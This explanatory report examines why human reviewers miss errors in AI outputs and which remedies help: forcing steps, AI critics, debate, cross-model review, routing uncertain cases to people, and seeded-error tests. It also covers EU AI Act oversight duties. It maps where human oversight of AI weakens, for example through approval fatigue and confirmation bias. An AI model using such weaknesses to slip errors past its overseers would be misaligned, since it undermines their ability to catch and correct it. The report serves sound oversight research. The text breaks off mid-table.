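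Reluctance to object can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer notices an odd phrase that is 20 times as common in wrong AI outputs as in right ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, the odds that this one is wrong are 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If only 1% are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the phrase raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A reviewer who objects only when an output is more likely wrong than right would reject it in the first case and accept it in the second. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, she should object whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, which means objecting in both cases.

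A more accurate AI could therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. If Wolfe's figures applied to AI review, a reviewer checking 1,000 outputs from each AI would miss 35 of a very bad AI's 500 errors and 3 of a good AI's 10. The reviewer would miss far fewer errors in total with the better AI, but each error it made would be about four times as likely to be missed. Lijo's search model also predicts a lower detection rate, even for a sensible reviewer.

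Researchers disagree about how often people miss rare targets because they fail to see them. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who rarely see a target get used to responding quickly, and often catch their own mistakes if they can correct their last response. On this view, a reviewer who can reopen a draft she has just approved is much better placed to fix a missed error than one whose approval sends the draft to a customer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), they instead attribute the misses to drifting attention.

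*Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers' Scientific American article about their radiology study, argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling themselves that the search is important doesn't help much. The researchers suggest that the effect might explain about half of the cancers missed in screening.

None of these experiments tested reviewers of AI-written text or code. They used images or road scenes, in which people usually know what the target looks like. A reviewer of a report may be looking for a wrong date, a missing fact or a bad inference. This could make rare errors even easier to miss, but people also have to read a text in order, which may keep them from giving up early. It is reasonable to expect some effect in AI review, but not to assume that the 30% figure applies.

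### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Once reviewers have seen an AI's answer, confirmation bias may lead them to favour evidence for it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this with people checking an AI's answers to two-choice questions on subjects they knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's accuracy was 75%, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

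In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read the AI's arguments for both possible answers.

In Study 2, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. A separate group of 10 people searched the web without AI help.

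| Who answered | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| People alone, without research | 55% | – |
| People alone, with web search | – | 73% |
| People who consulted the AI | 69% | 74% |
| People who consulted the AI and had the extra help | 73% | 73% |

No group did better than the AI alone. In Study 1, the conversations typically multiplied the odds participants gave the AI's answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. So people could partly tell the difference, but they still moved towards wrong answers.

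Reading arguments for both sides made people less inclined to follow the AI, and they were significantly more accurate on the questions it got wrong. This is promising, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the gain in overall accuracy wasn't significant. But the final probabilities given by people who read the arguments matched the truth less well, partly because these people were less confident in an AI that was usually right.

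Each person in Study 1 faced one question that the AI had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Most of the other 12 people guessed correctly or entered the opposite of what they meant. The share of people who detected the error was therefore closer to one in five than to the 38% who answered correctly. Catching contradictions also would not work on an AI that is consistently wrong.

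Study 2 gave people the outside evidence that Study 1 lacked. Researching the AI's answer raised their confidence in it on average, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped people somewhat in telling them apart.

One of the study's examples shows how this could happen. The task is to choose which of two Lojban sentences correctly translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in a single word, which the AI translates as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The AI's list of suggested checks also includes the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which is identical in both. Someone who looked it up would find that the AI had translated it correctly and might trust the answer more, even though the phrase can't show which sentence is right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants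 became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims.

The list of research questions didn't help people spot wrong answers, and made them slightly less willing to accept right ones. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful. In the first of two waves of participants, people with the list did worse than people without it. That difference disappeared in the second wave, which offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but that wave was also smaller and had different instructions.

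Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the AI was wrong on questions where websites are misleading too. In that case, careful, unbiased research would also have raised people's confidence in the wrong answer. A better test would compare people who had and had not seen the AI's answer on those questions. The group without AI help allows some comparison, but it had only 10 people, whose scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

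### A second look at a hopeful result

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an AI did better on hard questions than unaided people or the AI alone. They suggested that this was partly because participants cross-examined the AI.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer the factual questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the AI. The same pattern appeared in a replication. The researchers suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the AI's answer when they didn't.

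A person can score higher than an AI without detecting any of its errors if she answers the questions she knows and copies the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 20% of the questions and the AI gets 70% right, including 70% of the ones she knows. She then scores 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Her advantage disappears once the AI also answers all the questions she knows correctly.

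People probably asked more about questions they found hard, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. The explanation doesn't account for Bowman's other task, which tested reading comprehension. But it means that a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone, even if the person is not good at checking the AI.

### When approval becomes a habit

Some AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. If 1 request in 500 is harmful and a user receives 50 a day, she will see a harmful one about every ten working days. In between, she approves hundreds of harmless requests, and clicking "approve" may become automatic, which is often called approval fatigue.

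*Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, describes a related problem with hospital alarms. A nurse has seen so many false warnings of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that she dismisses them by reflex. Like the agent's user, she has stopped reading the message, though her habit is to ignore the machine rather than go along with it.

Direct evidence on agents is harder to find. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts literature reviews and stops at certain points until the researcher approves its work. After about 15 minutes of use, 35% of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. Those who expected the tool to save more time tended to report more trust. This suggests that compulsory approval doesn't by itself make people want to check, but the study didn't record whether they checked,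 and 15 minutes is too short for a habit to form.

If users become less careful as they approve more requests, the same user should be more likely to approve a harmful request after 200 harmless ones than after 10. A high approval rate alone wouldn't show this, because nearly every request may deserve approval.

The prescribing experiment gives little support to the idea that overload, rather than habit, makes reviewers miss errors. Interruptions didn't increase automation bias, and the students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced less mental load. The students had no deadline or competing work, so the result may not apply to a busy ward or a long queue of code changes.

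### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer may also miss an error because she doesn't know enough to recognise it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* distinguishes deskilling, in which experienced doctors lose diagnostic ability through sustained reliance on AI, from "never-skilling", in which trainees never develop it. For example, a student who always asks an AI for the possible causes of breathlessness may never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem.

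The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

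The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes could explain some of the fall. For example, doctors may have been more rushed or tired in the later period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how often they caught its mistakes.

Loss of skill can't explain most of the results described so far, because people made these mistakes within a single session, but it could make the other causes worse over time. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who has lost some of her knowledge takes longer to find each error, so she misses more errors even if she checks for the optimal length of time.

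### A bias, or a sensible saving of effort?

These explanations support two views of overreliance. One is that people skip checks that don't seem worth the effort. If so, they should accept fewer wrong outputs when checking gets easier, when mistakes have worse consequences for them, or when they learn how often the AI is wrong. The other is that people give the AI's answer too much weight, and would do so even if checking took no effort.

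Both views are probably partly true. The first fits the maze experiments well, and also the students who never opened the drug reference, since they risked nothing by skipping it. The freelancers in Study 2 are harder to explain this way. They did the research, and those in the second wave had $15 at stake on each question, yet they became more confident in wrong answers. Money has a limited effect in visual search too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but that a target's frequency had more influence than its reward.

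The balance may also depend on the task. Jovchevski and colleagues describe work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which all the evidence was easy to see, yet people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow advice that contradicted it. Skitka and colleagues thought attention and effort mattered more when evidence was harder to obtain. If they are right, better artifacts would mainly help people who don't look at the evidence, and would do less for those who have looked and still trust the machine.

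To tell the two views apart, researchers need to know what people understood before they decided. They could repeat the prescribing experiment with the relevant page already open, pay students for correct prescriptions, and ask them what the page says about the patient. Half would answer just before prescribing and half just afterwards, in case the question itself makes people more careful. The important cases are students who correctly say that a medicine is safe. If a false warning makes these students no more likely to leave the medicine out, the earlier mistakes came mostly from not looking at the page or not taking it in. If the warning does make them more likely to leave it out, saving effort can't be the explanation, because they have already read and understood the page.

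## What makes reviewers catch more errors?

An intervention can help reviewers catch more errors simply by making them reject more outputs, correct ones included. Researchers testing an intervention therefore have to measure false alarms as well as errors caught.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think before deciding. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

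In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three such steps on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the right ingredient. Some versions of the task showed people the suggestion immediately, while others required them to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

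| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, although people still did much better without any AI on the questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The forcing steps helped less with the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement. There, people followed the AI's wrong advice 26% of the time with a forcing step and 30% without, which is not a significant difference.

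Higher ratings for trust and preference went with worse performance when the AI was wrong, which partly supports the paper's well-known finding that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But the average ratings were close. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system often at an average of 3.62 with forcing steps and 3.78 without, which wasn't a significant difference. They did find the systems with forcing steps significantly more complex.

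People who enjoy difficult thinking seemed to benefit more from the steps. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be chance. But both groups improved by about 20 points at picking the ingredient, so the steps helped the other people too.

It isn't clear how widely the result holds. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, everyone committed to a guess before consulting the AI, but people still moved towards its wrong answers.

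Forcing steps also take time. A 30-second wait adds half an hour to a day with 60 outputs. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can take far longer, because the reviewer has to do the work the AI was supposed to save. This is reasonable for a radiologist rating a scan, but no doctor would write her own 52-page report to compare with the AI's. She could instead write down her view of the main disputed point, such as whether the accident caused the back injury, before reading the AI's report.

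A reviewer should probably not tell the AI what she decided. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that people's mistakes carried over into a chatbot's replies, which worsened both its advice and their final answers. Teaching people about AI and how to prompt it reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

### Accountability and pay

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, again using a simulated flight task. People held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Organisations have no reason to expect this benefit if they hold reviewers accountable for how many outputs they process instead.

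Paying people for correct answers has a more limited effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions asked, so that nobody could call relying on it sensible delegation.

| | No AI | With AI | With AI and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27% | 9% | 16% |
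| Admitted not knowing | 44% | 3% | 8% |

Financial incentives recovered only 7 of the 18 percentage points of accuracy that people lost by using the AI, so they would still have done better by ignoring it. Without AI, people got only 27% of answers right, so they may have had no good way to check the AI's answers, which makes extra effort less useful. Incentives worked better in the maze experiments, perhaps because people could check the AI's path.

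Accountability could also increase false alarms. A reviewer whose manager hears about every error she misses, but never about correct work she rejects, has a reason to reject anything doubtful. Counting both kinds of mistake would reduce this incentive.

### Warnings and lessons

General warnings are easy to give, but they don't help reviewers decide which outputs to doubt. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

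In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half spent around four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction. All then tried eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

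| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 56% | 49% (not significantly different) |
| Rejected right recommendations | 19% | 37% (significantly higher) |

If these differences carried over to 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, the lesson would lead people to catch about 4 more errors and raise about 170 more false alarms. With so few students, the true figures could be quite different, but the experiment gives no reason to think the lesson made them better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

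Students also usually failed to solve the puzzle after rejecting a wrong recommendation. Across both groups, they rejected wrong recommendations 69 times and then chose from the four remaining options. They picked the correct one 22 times (32%), not much better than guessing. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but they also rejected more right ones.

Other brief interventions have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and another in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. The second text may have helped because it gave people some idea of when to expect errors.

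Practice may also work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop where they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it and judged the reply. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others used a chatbot to solve science problems. When pupils used a suggested prompt that left out important information, those who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly higher final scores.

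The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is a large part of a reviewer's job.

The best evidence for warnings comes from a study of physicians that tested case-specific warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three AI models from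 different families supplied the ratings.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score also covered the cases with good recommendations, so the benefit outweighed any harm from doubting good advice. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. In the team's earlier trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when the recommendations contained errors, although only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

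Deliberate errors may be unusually easy for other AI models to spot, because those models aren't prone to making the same mistake. But models can share the errors they make unintentionally. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A traffic light based on other models could therefore show green for an answer that all of them get wrong.

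### Critics and debates with human reviewers

A second AI can also point out a possible error and explain it, which gives the reviewer something specific to check. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that points out problems in code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also invented some. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so their main contribution was filtering out its false alarms.

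In debate, two AI models argue for different answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges, who answered questions about stories they couldn't read. The models could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. This gain is large, but 60% is too low a baseline for most reviewers, who can open the source themselves. The debaters also had a text that settled the question. Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers on subjects they knew little about, and found a less certain benefit.

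A critic is itself an automated aid, and reviewers may rely on it too much. Someone who sees it flag two minor problems in a report could assume the rest is fine, much as false warnings may have drawn students' attention away from the dangerous medicine in the prescribing experiment. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often people catch the errors the critic misses with and without its comments.

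### Using a different model to review the work

Two studies from October 2026 test review methods that do better than simpler AI reviewers, but they mostly measure how models perform without people. Song tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the list of planted errors.

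Two reviews by new sessions of Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (43%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%), a significant improvement. Only 35 of those 85 errors appeared in both reviews, so the two models found partly different errors.

The improvement doesn't prove that variety matters. On the 29 pieces with complete data, a mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, which is not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The language of the reviews may also have favoured the mixed pair. The answer key was in Korean, and 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English, so the matching program could have missed some correct findings in those English reviews.

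The 526 successful reviews by models other than Claude included 1,995 comments that matched no seeded error, or nearly four per review. Some of these may describe real problems that nobody planted, but a person would have to check each one to find out. If each check takes three minutes, the unmatched comments in an average review would take about 11 minutes. A recurring mistake was to claim that a real tool or feature didn't exist, perhaps because the reviewing model's training data didn't include it. Checking only the comments labelled "major" or "critical" would still leave many unmatched ones to check, since 55% of them had one of those labels, compared with 70% of the matched comments.

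### Proposing an error, then checking it

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, try to reduce false alarms by dividing the search for errors into two jobs. They work on mathematical solutions, which experts have little time to check:

1. A proposer splits the solution into parts, looks for errors in the whole and in each part, and lists anything suspicious.
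2. A validator takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to make the solution wrong. It repeats this judgement 16 times.
3. The system rejects the solution if the share of "serious" votes for any one error reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the solution goes to an expert.

The idea is that checking a suspected error is a narrower task than searching the entire solution for one. With the threshold set to discard at most 5% of valid solutions, the system rejected 70% of invalid solutions on one set of competition problems. The simpler method of asking a model to judge the whole solution 16 times rejected 38%.

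To see what this means for experts, let p be the share of solutions that are valid, T the share of invalid ones that the system rejects, and F the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The number of solutions an expert reads for each valid one is:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

If 5% of solutions are valid and F is also 5%, the expert reads about 13 solutions for each valid one with the simpler method and about 7 with the new one. But 1 in 20 valid solutions never reaches her. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same problems they used for testing, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse.

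Experts took part only in the case studies. The system reported mistakes in 11 mathematics papers released by OpenAI, and experts confirmed mistakes in all 11, though the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. This is good evidence that the system can find errors worth an expert's time. The benchmark results don't show whether experts catch more of the remaining errors when they have fewer solutions to read.

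### Sending people only the uncertain cases

An organisation can also change which outputs reach a person. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how to do this in their fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 80% of the statements that GPT-4o rated 80% likely were true.

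Let x be the AI's estimate. Accepting its verdict without review is correct with probability x if it says "true" and 1 − x if it says "false", so the accuracy is whichever of these is larger. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing x. The best choice is to give the statement to a person when:

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

At x = 0.5, the AI was no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62% of the time. Below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest.

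People did worse than the AI's estimate, even though they could see it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. For example, 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%, but this only slightly affected the quality of their judgements.

The second stage tested five policies on 2,000 new people. The times below are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

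| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three simplified estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

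The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Dividing the cases between the AI and people did better than either full automation or full human review, and took less than half the human time of full review. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

One objection is that nobody reviews the AI's confident errors, which may be the most dangerous ones because nothing marks them as doubtful. The experiment is a partial answer, because it suggests that reviewing statements with an estimate of 81% would lower accuracy. People who saw that estimate judged about 78% of the statements correctly. The AI's verdict would be wrong on 19 out of 100 such statements, so if people corrected 10 of those errors, they must also have overturned about 13 correct verdicts.

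That answer holds only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If missing an error is ten times as bad as overturning a correct verdict, correcting 10 errors is well worth overturning 13 correct verdicts. Counting the mistakes equally is reasonable for fact-checking trivia, but not for approving medicines. The method can weight the two kinds of mistake differently, and people would then review more of the confident cases.

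The policy also depends on the confidence estimates staying accurate. An organisation needs examples with known answers to calibrate them, and has to recalibrate when the work changes. V(x) can also change with the reviewers. These participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement. Experts with good provenance links might outperform the AI over a wider range, and if so, it would make sense to send them more cases.

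Better AI reduces the role of people in this task. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, working alone, would be right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are based on the earlier participants' behaviour, and nobody has tested them on new participants.

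Even under that best policy, about 133 of every 1,000 verdicts would disagree with the official answer. A rough calculation suggests that 80 to 90 of those would be automated verdicts that no person had seen. Some of the official answers are doubtful, however. The researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and judged only 8 to be genuine. An organisation would have to check a random sample of its automated decisions to learn how many real errors it was letting through.

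### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Effect | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps | Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% | Extra time, and probably less benefit from good advice | Moderate: 199 online workers, but a later test with 373 people failed |
| Accountability for accuracy | Fewer errors of omission and commission | Possibly more false alarms | Limited: a flight simulation from 2000 |
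| Pay for correct answers | Accuracy rose from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% without AI | The payments | Moderate: a bonus also helped in mazes |
| General warnings and short lessons | No consistent benefit | More rejection of good advice in one study | Weak and mixed |
| Practical workshop | Better judgement of AI answers | Two hours per pupil | Weak: 116 pupils, not randomly assigned |
| Benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case | Diagnostic score rose by 7.6 points | Three more AI opinions per case | Promising: one randomised trial with 72 physicians and deliberate errors |
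| AI critic | People caught more bugs | Invented bugs | Moderate: human reviewers, with 2024 models |
| AI debate | Judges' accuracy was 88%, compared with 60% | Time to read the arguments | Moderate: human judges who could not read the source |
| Review by a different model | Seeded errors found rose from 43% to 57% | Nearly four unmatched comments per review | Limited: models alone |
| Proposing and then validating errors | Invalid solutions reaching experts fell by 34% to 52% | Up to 5% of valid solutions discarded | Limited: models alone, with experts only in case studies |
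| Automating confident cases | Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.9%, with less than half the human time | No review of confident errors | Strong for this task: 2,000 people, but only one kind of work |

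## How can an organisation tell whether its human review works?

A remedy that helped physicians in a trial may do little for a bank's loan officers, so an organisation that relies on human review has to find out how many errors its own reviewers catch. European law will soon give some organisations another reason to do this.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for high-risk systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring and asylum, and AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The system's design must also enable them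 to remain aware of automation bias.

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' responsibilities. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Build a system that people can oversee effectively, and enable them to stay aware of automation bias | Follow the provider's instructions, and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
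| Causes of automation bias it controls | The interface, the information on the screen and the instructions | Workload, training, accountability and working conditions |

Only the provider's duty mentions automation bias, although the bias occurs in the deployer's offices. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the two articles together and require deployers to address the bias too.

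The Act has stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt uses such as policing and border control. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%, but they catch fewer if the same lookalikes fool them both.

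These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new copies. Even so, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment left Article 14 unchanged but softened a separate duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's learning but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

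### Why the duty is hard to enforce

General warnings that people tend to trust machines too much have worked poorly in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier also think a provider could not satisfy Article 14 just by adding such a warning to the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, evidence that automation bias occurred could show that a provider or deployer had failed in its duty.

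One bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, because an unbiased reviewer could have made the same mistake. An investigator would need to examine many decisions or repeat the review as an experiment, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too slow and expensive for most legal cases.

The investigator would also need to know the right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised minimum, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who approves the list may have deferred to the tool or reasonably decided that a difference of one person means little.

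Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the most practical evidence is an expert's opinion of the conditions in which people reviewed the AI's work, based on records such as time stamps. If a doctor approves a 52-page report 40 seconds after opening it, she can't have read it. But a long review doesn't prove that she checked it well. In the Microsoft study of agent traces, people spent nearly four minutes on each answer and still accepted almost half of the wrong ones.

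The duty could also lead reviewers to reject correct outputs. A provider worried about overreliance could express doubt about every output so that reviewers reject more of them. The false alarms would harm the deployer and anyone wrongly refused a loan that the AI had correctly recommended.

Some systems could be exempt from the duty. The Act lets a provider decide that a system for a use listed in Annex III isn't high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. No authority has to approve this decision before the system goes on sale. A provider can therefore rely on human review to claim the exemption without anyone having to show that the review works.

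### When a review rule protects a bad system

Ben Green opposes using human oversight as the main safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't do what the policies require. He thinks the policies make matters worse by giving governments a false sense of security about faulty systems and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

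Suppose a benefits agency would not buy a system that is wrong in 10% of cases, but buys it because a caseworker will review every decision. If she catches 60% of the errors, 4% of decisions are still wrong. The agency might have avoided these errors by not buying the system, but it may have been making more mistakes before, so it also needs to know its old error rate.

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, and the justification would then go through democratic review.

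Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14 is the best reply to Green. If the law requires oversight to be effective, appointing a reviewer isn't enough, and a review that misses most errors doesn't make a faulty system lawful. But this reply depends on someone measuring how well the review works, and the Act sets no minimum detection rate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers would require anything so expensive.

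Green's claim that people can't do the job is also too general, since people catch many more errors on some tasks than on others. An agency could test its reviewers before it adopts a system to find out which kind of task they would face, and the results would be useful in the democratic review that Green wants.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

An organisation can run such a test in four steps:

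1. Collect mistakes that the AI has really made in this kind of work, and copy them into outputs that experts have already checked.
2. Mix these outputs into the reviewers' normal queue, and keep a private list of them.
3. Record whether the reviewer catches each error, how long she takes and which sources she opens.
4. Remove every seeded error before the work goes to anyone who might use it.

Suppose the organisation seeds 50 errors and its reviewers catch 30. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%, so reviewers could plausibly be missing anywhere from about 28% to 54% of such errors. Seeding 200 errors and catching 120 would narrow the detection interval to about 53% to 67%.

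The organisation can then estimate how many of all its outputs still contain an error after review:

escaped errors = AI's error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If the AI is wrong in 4% of items, about 1.6% of all items still contain an error after review. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, the true figure could be from about 1.1% to 2.2%. These figures assume that reviewers catch natural errors as often as seeded ones and correct every error they catch.

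The organisation also has to estimate the 4% error rate, which experts could do by auditing a random sample of outputs before the reviewers see them. If they found 12 errors in 300 outputs, the estimate would be 4%, but the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.3% to 6.9%.

### Why the detection rate alone is misleading

A reviewer can reach a 60% detection rate without reading anything by rejecting 60% of outputs at random. The table shows three hypothetical reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs, 40 of which are wrong.

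| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 5% | 24 | 16 | 48 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 32 | 8 | 192 |
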